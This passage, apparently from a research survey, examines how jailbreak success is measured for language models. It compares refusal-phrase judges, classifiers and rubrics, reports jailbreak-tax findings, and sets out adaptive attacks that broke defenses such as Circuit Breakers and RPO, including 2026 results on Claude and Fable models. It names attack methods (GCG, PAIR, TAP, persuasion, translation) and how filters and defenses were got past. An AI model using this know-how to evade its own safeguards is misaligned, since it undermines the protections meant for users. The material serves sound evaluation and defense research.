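Chao and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. They collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' answers, had three experts label them, and added 100 harmless examples that look similar to harmful ones. The phrase rule agreed with the correct label 56.0% of the time. It missed only 9.1% of the real jailbreaks, but it counted 64.2% of the other answers as jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues gave it random harmless paragraphs in place of answers, and it correctly rejected only 28.2% of them.

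The measured success rate also depends on where the researcher cuts off the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length alone could change a success rate based on phrase matching by up to 30%. A longer answer is more likely to contain one of the listed phrases, so an attack looks more successful when answers are cut short. Earlier papers did not use a standard length.

### Classifiers and rubrics

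A trained classifier reads the request and the answer together. HarmBench built one by having GPT-4 label answers from many chat models, then fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the cases where its labels differed from GPT-4's. After 15 repetitions, the classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a test set, compared with 69.9% for the phrase rule.

On the 300 examples in JailbreakBench, the same classifier agreed with the labels only 78.3% of the time, largely because it flagged many of the harmless ones. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers evidently doesn't carry over to another. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. Meade's group used Llama Guard in its transfer tests, so the group may have overlooked some suffixes that did transfer.

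HarmBench's classifier counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the model writes code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to measure a model's safety training separately from its competence. It suits a developer checking whether the model refuses, but not someone measuring how much an attacker gains.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to provide one. Their judge is a general-purpose language model with a written rubric. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

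(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. A non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales also scores 0.

To check the score, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to requests altered with 17 kinds of jailbreak, and treated the median rating of each answer as correct. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a judge overrated the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

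| Judge | Bias | Match with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal phrase | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase rule tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. The classifier and the rubric did about equally well, even though they define success differently.

Under this rubric, the judge rates whether an answer is convincing, but a wrong answer can be very convincing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a version in which the judge rates how correct the answer is instead. That is closer to what matters, but it requires the judge to know the right answer.

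### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared the three newer kinds of judge on 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The first judge was the phrase rule. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Qwen3-30B, an open model, with the StrongREJECT rubric, and it counted any score above 0.5 as a success. These are the averages over the three target models for six of the eight attacks:

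| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource-language attacks translate the request into a language with little training text and translate the answer back. Of the eight attacks, they ranked first under the phrase rule and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help with the request. Souly and colleagues had noticed the same problem two years earlier, when they tried to reproduce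 a published 43% success rate for translation into Scots Gaelic on GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

The classifier counted no successes for the fictional scenario, where the rubric counted 56 out of 150, but it rated the translation attacks far higher than the rubric did. Nobody labeled these answers independently, so the experiment can't show which judge was right about the fictional scenario. When an attack produced several answers, the phrase rule and the rubric counted the best one, while the classifier scored one picked by a separate program.

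The rubric scores may favor the persuasion attack, because Qwen3-30B both wrote that attack's prompts and applied the rubric. A model may be inclined to approve of answers to its own prompts, and the persuasion attack got the highest rubric score, including 100% on Vicuna. Each attack was run only once, on 50 requests per model, so small differences in the table mean little, but a drop from 96.0% to 2.7% is too large to be chance.

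The last row gives a baseline for interpreting the others. Under the rubric, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests when the researchers sent them unchanged. GCG reached 34% on the same model, so at most 10 percentage points are clearly due to the suffix. Meade's group subtracted such a baseline, but most papers don't.

### How many answers the attacker gets

On Vicuna, the rubric judge initially scored rewriting at 64% and the fictional scenario at 32%. But rewriting could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the fictional scenario only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five answers, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting 16%. This change also cut the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

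They also sent Llama-2-7B-Chat the unchanged requests 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. In the main test, none of these requests had succeeded on this model according to any judge. This time, at least one answer was judged a success for every request under the phrase rule, for 80% of requests under the classifier and for 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers read the answers and, using informal criteria, estimated the true figure at about 42%. Much of the apparent success was incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, but the model still eventually gave harmful answers to a large share of the requests it had refused in the main test.

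Making more attempts at a request gives an attack more chances to succeed, but it also gives the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of failed answers, and these errors are independent. If an attack that never works produces 50 answers to each request, the chance of at least one false success per request is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. A judge accurate enough to score single answers may therefore be useless for scoring attacks that make many attempts.

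### When two success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

A published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat violates the first condition. It reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for a rival attack called Generation Exploitation. However, GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation sampled 392 under various settings and kept the most harmful-looking one. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, for example by using the suffixes from its earlier steps, as Liao and Sun did.

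Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much a jailbreak adds beyond repeating the plain request. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as harmful. In the study that had published these requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and Nguyen's experiment suggests that some of the 83% may have been nonsense. Still, an attack that makes 50 attempts should do better than sending the plain request 50 times, and few papers check whether it does.

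The second condition can fail because many of those 160 requests were not really harmful, and answering an acceptable request is not a safety failure. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable.

It can also fail because of the judge, even if every study uses the same one. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. On average, the reported rate for single answers is

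TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first model, it recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. In practice, Andriushchenko's group noticed that their judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones because the model phrased them unusually. The errors can also vary between attacks, since suffixes of random-looking tokens may produce more of the confused answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

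### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench fixed in place

HarmBench is one of two benchmarks from early 2024 that tried to make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues, who built it, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. HarmBench standardizes the requests, the length of the answers (512 tokens) and the final judge. It has 510 requests, 400 of them text only, and reserves 410 for final tests. Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct requests among the roughly 500 in AdvBench, so an attack that works well on one common topic raises its score a lot. HarmBench also provides a separate classifier for use during the search, so that an attack can't improve its result by exploiting quirks of the final judge.

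The first HarmBench comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 models. It included versions of GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt that the researchers had adapted using ideas from GCG. They left out ARCA because its code gave poor results for targets longer than a few tokens. GCG was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. These results are for models available in early 2024.

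JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, and puts more weight on letting others check the results. It publishes the prompts, answers and settings behind each score. Its judge, Llama-3-70B with a fixed prompt, agreed with the labels 90.7% of the time. GPT-4 did almost as well, but OpenAI can change or withdraw it, whereas anyone can keep a copy of Llama-3-70B. Attackers may not use the judge during the search.

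| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Hand-written prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The GCG figures for the two GPT models come from suffixes made on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower scores to harder requests and a more cautious judge.

They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, and Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's robustness may therefore come from a general reluctance to discuss certain subjects, which an attack success rate can't show.

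JailbreakBench and HarmBench are both shared benchmarks, but an attack's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. JailbreakBench stops answers at 150 tokens by default, less than a third of HarmBench's limit, and its judge works differently.

### Whether the answer is any use

Even a good judge can rarely tell whether harmful instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

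tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

The second accuracy covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school math problems. PAIR's tax on this model was 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. PAIR's attacker model was instructed to change only the text around the question.

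Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. When the researchers countermanded the instruction to refuse, the model answered as well as before, so the refusal training had not destroyed its ability to answer. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with example conversations also had little effect on accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and the larger Llama models did not lose less than the smaller ones. In a more realistic test, the researchers reworded math problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them without any special training. PAIR and TAP got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

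Souly and colleagues had found a similar effect by giving jailbreak prompts to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers in this one. This explains why the phrase rule ranked attacks so badly. Yet PAIR was one of the two most effective jailbreaks under their rubric, and it had the highest jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, in mathematics. The two studies used different tasks, but a rubric that rewards convincing answers would also miss many reasoning errors.

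Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less on recent models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

Part of the difference from the earlier study comes from the models. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the text, so a model has to decode the question before it can answer. Opus can decode some that Haiku can't. In a sample of transcripts from three models, successful decoding was associated with correct answers. GCG suffixes, which leave the question readable, barely reduce accuracy on any of the models.

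The two studies also tested different attacks. PAIR and TAP, which had the highest taxes in 2025, use a language model to rewrite the prompt, and none of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study does this. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the measured tax. Their results therefore don't show that PAIR would leave Opus 4.6's performance intact.

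The tax still exists for hard tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on those that need the most reasoning. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, the tax averaged 40% across a selection of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on the tax for safety, and the evidence supports them for questions that a model can answer in one reply.

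### Which results survive a stricter count

Most of the early failures would still be failures if success were counted differently. GBDA and PEZ almost always failed in tests by Zou's group, even though the phrase rule is generous and misses few real successes. A stricter judge could only have lowered their success rates. ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna is less certain, because Carlini's group counted only the chosen words, so any other abuse the attack provoked went uncounted.

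AutoPrompt's 95% success rate on Vicuna is among the least reliable of the successes. It was measured with the phrase rule, and in Nguyen's test, Vicuna's responses to 30% of requests counted as successes under that rule without any attack.

GCG's advantage over the earlier optimizers is well supported, because part of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. In the exact-string test, GCG was far ahead of AutoPrompt on both models, and GBDA and PEZ never succeeded. GCG's rate of real jailbreaks is much less certain. On Llama 2, estimates from the stricter judges range from 3% to 32%, although Nguyen's group ran only half the usual number of steps.

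Random search with a hand-written prompt holds up best, with a 90% success rate on Llama 2 under a judge it could not optimize against. PAIR and the persuasion attack also hold up on several models. Souly and colleagues found these two the most effective of 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, while most of the others scored far below their published rates. But when they took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on every model. That figure overstates how well the attacks work, because it allows 37 attempts per request and counts only the one the judge scored highest. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only seemed vulnerable because judges were lenient.

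## Fixed attacks and attacks adapted to a defense

Even a carefully counted success rate covers only the attacks that someone ran. This matters most when developers test a defense. Suppose a developer collects 100 prompts that once made a model answer the question about Oslo with pineapples, then trains the model until the attack success rate on those prompts falls from 100% to zero. A slightly different prompt may still work, and an attacker who sees the old ones fail will look for one.

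GCG at its default settings is a harder test because it searches for new inputs, but its designers chose those settings for models without extra defenses. The Trojan Detection Challenge and the "purple" experiments showed that GCG with these settings can fail on models that a better-tuned or longer search would break.

By 2019, image researchers had a stricter rule that the defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason in their guide to testing defenses. Passing random tests is weak evidence that no attack works. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may succeed quickly.

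The guide therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are changed to suit a particular defense by someone who knows exactly how it works. The defender should work out why existing attacks fail and then try to remove the obstacle. Running the best existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them on other systems. Carlini and his co-authors want defenders to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker.

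They also suggest ways to check the attack itself. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack stopped too early. If an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, the defense has probably made the gradient useless. This second check doesn't work for text, because random search with a hand-written prompt has beaten GCG by a wide margin even on models with no added defense.

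### The 2023 case for simple defenses

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues asked in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) whether text might be easier to defend than images. They tested standard kinds of defense from image research against GCG suffixes optimized on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco.

One defense rejects text that a language model finds very unlikely. It computes the perplexity of a prompt of n tokens:

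log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 10%, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of one in 10,000, as might happen in a string of unrelated tokens. Jain's group set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt, but it also rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary requests, too many for a chat service.

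The researchers then adapted the attack by adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards fluent text. As they gave this term more weight, the attack's success rate soon fell below the rate for requests with no suffix. GCG could find strings that changed the model's answer and strings that read smoothly, but had great trouble finding strings that did both. Someone attacking an image model would have expected to meet both goals easily.

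Two other defenses change the prompt before it reaches the target model. One has ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. The other randomly breaks tokens into smaller pieces, so the target no longer receives the exact tokens GCG produced.

| Treatment of the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix, no defense | 79% | 96% |
| Suffix, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
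| Suffix, tokens broken up | 52% | 52% |
| No suffix, no defense | 5% | 31% |

Paraphrasing brought the success rate back to about what the plain requests achieved. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%. The suffixes were optimized without the defense, so these results are for a fixed attack. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could probably adapt to it, and that doing so without them would be harder.

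They argued for simple defenses because attacks on language models already take so much computation. They estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on images, where a single gradient computation can be enough. Any defense that gives the optimizer a second goal adds to this and might make an attack impractical. They therefore proposed limiting the number of model evaluations an attacker can use in tests, whereas image researchers had limited how much an attacker could change the picture.

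Slow attack generation also hurt defenders, because adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training and a single GCG suffix could take hours to produce. Jain's group had to use human-written prompts instead, and GCG still succeeded against the resulting models about 95% of the time.

Jain and colleagues didn't claim that the advantage would last. They listed better text optimizers as the most important open question, and expected that such optimizers would make language models about as hard to defend as image classifiers. Even against fixed attacks, their results don't hold for every model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral-7B the rate was 60% with paraphrasing and 50% without. (The Mistral figures are provisional and come from a rule-based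 judge.)

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The defenses were of four kinds: special instructions in the prompt, training against known attacks, separate filters, and detection methods that depend on a secret. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, or human attackers.

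The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. They also got past the filters and other detectors in most cases, although Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Only two of the twelve experiments concern jailbreaks, and the others test prompt injection. One tests RPO (robust prompt optimization), a defense that uses gradients much as GCG does, but to find text that makes the model refuse. The developer tests this text against known attacks and adds it to every prompt. On HarmBench requests, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded 100% of the time against the other jailbreak defense, Circuit Breakers.

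The attacker model's instructions included the methods section of the paper that had introduced the defense. The attacker model made five attempts per session, with feedback after each, and had 32 sessions per request, for a total of 160 attempts. If a defended model complied 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 160 would be 96%. Some of the increase over the original results may therefore come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. Nasr's group checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are a less likely explanation.

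The prompt injection experiments show more clearly what fixed tests miss, because they include models with no defense. The benchmark's stored attack never succeeded on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so adding a defense that did nothing would also have given an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded on the same undefended model 75% of the time.

The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini when the researchers added a defense to the model's prompt. It succeeded 47% of the time with a defense that marks which text to trust and 69% of the time with one that repeats the user's request, so these defenses may have helped a little. Against the three other models tested, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with either defense.

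*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested several defenses on Qwen3-4B and compared the most successful fixed attack against each defense with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one. It is unclear whether adaptive attacks failed more than half the time on Qwen because the defenses were stronger or because the attacks were weaker.

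Results from Nasr's group also suggest that adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr's group had concluded from image defenses that they can't be. Nasr's group used one search program against eight of the twelve text defenses without tuning its settings for each. A language model can read feedback from a new system and respond to it, which gradient descent can't do. People still had to choose the type of attack and decide how to score progress.

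### Circuit Breakers under successive attacks

The apparent strength of Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, can depend heavily on who attacks it. Developers train the model to disrupt its own internal activations when they start to lead to harmful content. The aim is to stop harmful answers whatever prompt or attack is used.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues attacked a model built on Llama-3-8B. They ran six automated attacks with default settings, including GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR, on 240 HarmBench requests. They also hired experienced people to attack the model in multi-turn conversations.

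*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It describes another attack on Circuit Breakers, in which Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack that the defense's designers had used in their evaluation. The modified attack succeeded every time against both released models.

| Attack on Circuit Breakers | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Best of six automated attacks, default settings | 5.4% |
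| At least one of the six succeeds | 8.3% |
| People, over several turns | 51.7% |
| Attacker model trained against the defense | 100% |
| Modified attack on embeddings | 100% |

The last result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it looks, because that attack changes embeddings directly and can use vectors that no text produces, as the image attacks of 2023 could. The trained attacker writes ordinary text, so its result shows that working prompts existed. A developer who had seen only the first two rows could easily have concluded that few such prompts existed.

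### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on text unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work on whole pieces of text instead. They report a gradient attack for only one defense, RPO, where it did very well. "Unreliable" here means that GCG can work, but researchers can't count on it to expose a weak defense the way image researchers can usually count on projected gradient descent.

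Some of the researchers who found in 2023 that text optimizers were too weak to test a model still didn't trust them to test a defense more than two years later. Jain's group had expected simple defenses to lose their advantage if someone built a much better token optimizer. But in the experiments by Nasr's group, attackers that didn't use gradients to optimize tokens broke most defenses.

People did even better than the automated search. The study included a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to make AI agents follow hidden instructions. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

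That comparison sets one run of a program against the combined results of many people. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance in a given scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time, even though the program would do better than nearly all of them individually. In the actual competition, fewer than 5% of submissions worked in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and defense.

The gap is smaller when the program is compared with individual people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues also expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. The 100% figure therefore shows that the search missed attacks that existed, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical expert beats a program.

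Li and colleagues found a larger human advantage on jailbreaks, but the human attackers could hold a conversation with the model and the automated attacks could not. Up to three people tried each request, for up to half an hour each, and could build on the model's earlier replies. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. The researchers urge caution for this reason, as the advantage may come from the conversation as much as from human skill.

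The developers of a second defense, Cygnet, had reported that automated attacks never succeeded against it, which made it look stronger than Circuit Breakers. In their tests, however, people broke Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, compared with 51.7% for Circuit Breakers. Testing with automated attacks may therefore rank defenses in the wrong order as well as overstate their strength.

By mid-2026, a program had beaten people in one such comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained with as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. It trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios it hadn't trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI announced these figures without saying how many attempts each side made, so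 the size of the lead is hard to interpret. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim that automated attacks generally do worse than people.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol version fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But GPT-Red had finished training by then, so although it can still revise a prompt after a refusal, it hasn't learned from the new model's weaknesses. Carlini's group warned in 2019 against testing a defense only with attacks used to train it, and Nasr and colleagues similarly advise developers not to treat the Nasr group's attacks as a target. A fairer test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 or use a different kind of attacker.

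### Whether anyone can measure progress

Rando and colleagues argue that these difficulties come partly from the problems themselves, not just from poor testing. They think the problems in attacking and defending language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier image problems, and that the field may spend another decade without meaningful progress.

Jailbreak attacks are hard to compare partly because they have no natural limits. An image attacker may change each pixel only slightly, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would not reveal a flaw in the model. Researchers share this limit, so their results are comparable. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the input was, so jailbreak researchers accept any input, and two attacks rarely work under the same restrictions.

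The search for the worst input is also much less reliable. Rando's group describes optimization over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and says the best attacks often come from people. Without a strong automatic attack, defenders can't tell how bad the worst case is. Results are hard to reproduce because providers update closed models without notice. A defense can also look excellent because it refuses too much or because it resembles the judge used to score it.

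Rando and colleagues answer several opposing views, including the view that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that real attacks deserve study, but want researchers to separate demonstrating real dangers from gaining scientific understanding. A demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, but scientific understanding needs narrow problems with exact definitions, such as jailbreaks with a fixed number of added tokens.

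Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chat model should never give instructions for explosives, while an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando's group replies that this rule is hard to define and test because the same information can take many forms.

Some people also point out that newer models are harder to attack. The paper accepts that this may generally be true, but distinguishes the average case from the worst case. Fewer attacks may work on a new model while a determined attacker still finds one. Its authors believe developers have barely improved the worst case. They also agree that the several layers of protection some companies combine do protect users, but say the layers' complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them thoroughly.

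Their argument is strongest on the worst case, for which Circuit Breakers is a good example, and weaker on the search itself. Making a model output an exact string is the kind of narrow problem they recommend, and GCG and its successors have measurably improved the search on it. That result can be checked without a judge, but how much the improvement helps with jailbreaks is much harder to measure.

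### How much computation to allow the attacker

A developer might object that this testing assumes an unrealistic opponent, since few real attackers can train a model to break one product. Jain's group had argued that a defense is worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation.

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power. They argue that computer security normally makes this assumption, and that they are testing whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. A defense tested only against a weak attacker may look stronger than it is. They accept that a defense can work by making attacks require a lot of computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, and they don't think a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours deserves the same confidence.

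Their search attack also needed few queries. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense. These figures cover only successful prompt injection attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attacks on the two jailbreak defenses surely needed more queries. Still, an attacker could realistically make a hundred queries.

The objection still matters somewhat to companies that sell access to a model, because an attacker who needs more queries is easier to notice. It doesn't affect the question left open in 2023, which was whether failed attacks meant that a model was robust. One working prompt shows that the model isn't robust, however long the prompt took to find.

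Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting success at several budgets. The 2019 guide for images recommends plotting a curve of success against the permitted change to the image. For text, the budget could be the number of queries. A curve that levels off does not prove robustness. The search by Nasr's group usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people found a working attack in every scenario where the search had failed.

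## Automated attacks against the leading models of 2026

Nasr's group attacked a small number of scenarios with up to several hundred queries each. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covered many more requests, mostly with far fewer queries per request. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, sent 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from malware to copyright infringement, to three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker could see only the models' text responses.

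Two of the four kinds of attack, TAP and PAIR, use refusals to revise their prompts. TAP, the tree search, is limited here to three rounds in which the attacker model writes three variants of each prompt and keeps the best four, which allows roughly 24 prompts per request. PAIR runs eight parallel exchanges of up to 12 rounds each. The persuasion attack rewrites each request once and gets no feedback. The fourth kind applies six fixed disguises to each request, such as an encoding or a standard role-play text.

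During an attack, a fast scoring model flagged likely successes. Franco then showed every flagged answer to five models from five companies and counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
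| Static disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures are rough because those runs covered only 38 of the 55 subjects for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. For static disguises, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with six attempts per request. Even if every success on Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests. None of the four attacks optimizes tokens as GCG does, because that requires the model's weights, and suffixes optimized on open models rarely work on recent closed ones.

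About half of the successful tree searches succeeded in the first round, and Franco concludes that more rounds would help the attacker little. But three rounds are weak evidence of what thirty would achieve. Some decline from round to round is inevitable because attacks succeed on the easiest requests first, and the search by Nasr's group kept improving for 100 to 200 queries. Franco's figures also aren't comparable with TAP's earlier results on Claude 3 Opus, which came from different requests, a single judge and far more queries.

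### Requests that got no answer

The models often returned empty replies. Across the tree search and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so attacks have a lower success rate against a model that returns more of them, even if its answers are no safer.

When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, tree search's success rates were much closer across the three models, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The rates for persuasion stayed far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Franco interprets this to mean that Fable 5 owed most of its lead under tree search to attempts that got no answer, and that the models do differ in how well they resist persuasion.

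Counting only answered attempts compares the models on different sets of prompts. If the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered were mainly the ones most likely to work, its 9.7% attack success rate comes from weaker prompts and understates the model's vulnerability. If the unanswered prompts would have failed anyway, the rate overstates it. An attacker seeking a harmful answer from the service also fails when it gives no answer, so for the attacker, the success rate over all requests is the one that matters.

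Franco doesn't explain the silence. One possible cause is the filters that Anthropic runs alongside the Fable models, which can block an exchange regardless of what the model would have written. Franco did not set out to test these filters, but reached the models through an ordinary commercial service, where the filters may well have been running. The results by subject fit this explanation. On cybersecurity, which the filters target, tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 9.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1.

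### Whether the newest model was the weakest

Pooling the two attacks that all three models faced, Franco finds success rates of 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. So the newest model in the study was the easiest to jailbreak. (It is no longer Anthropic's newest, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.)

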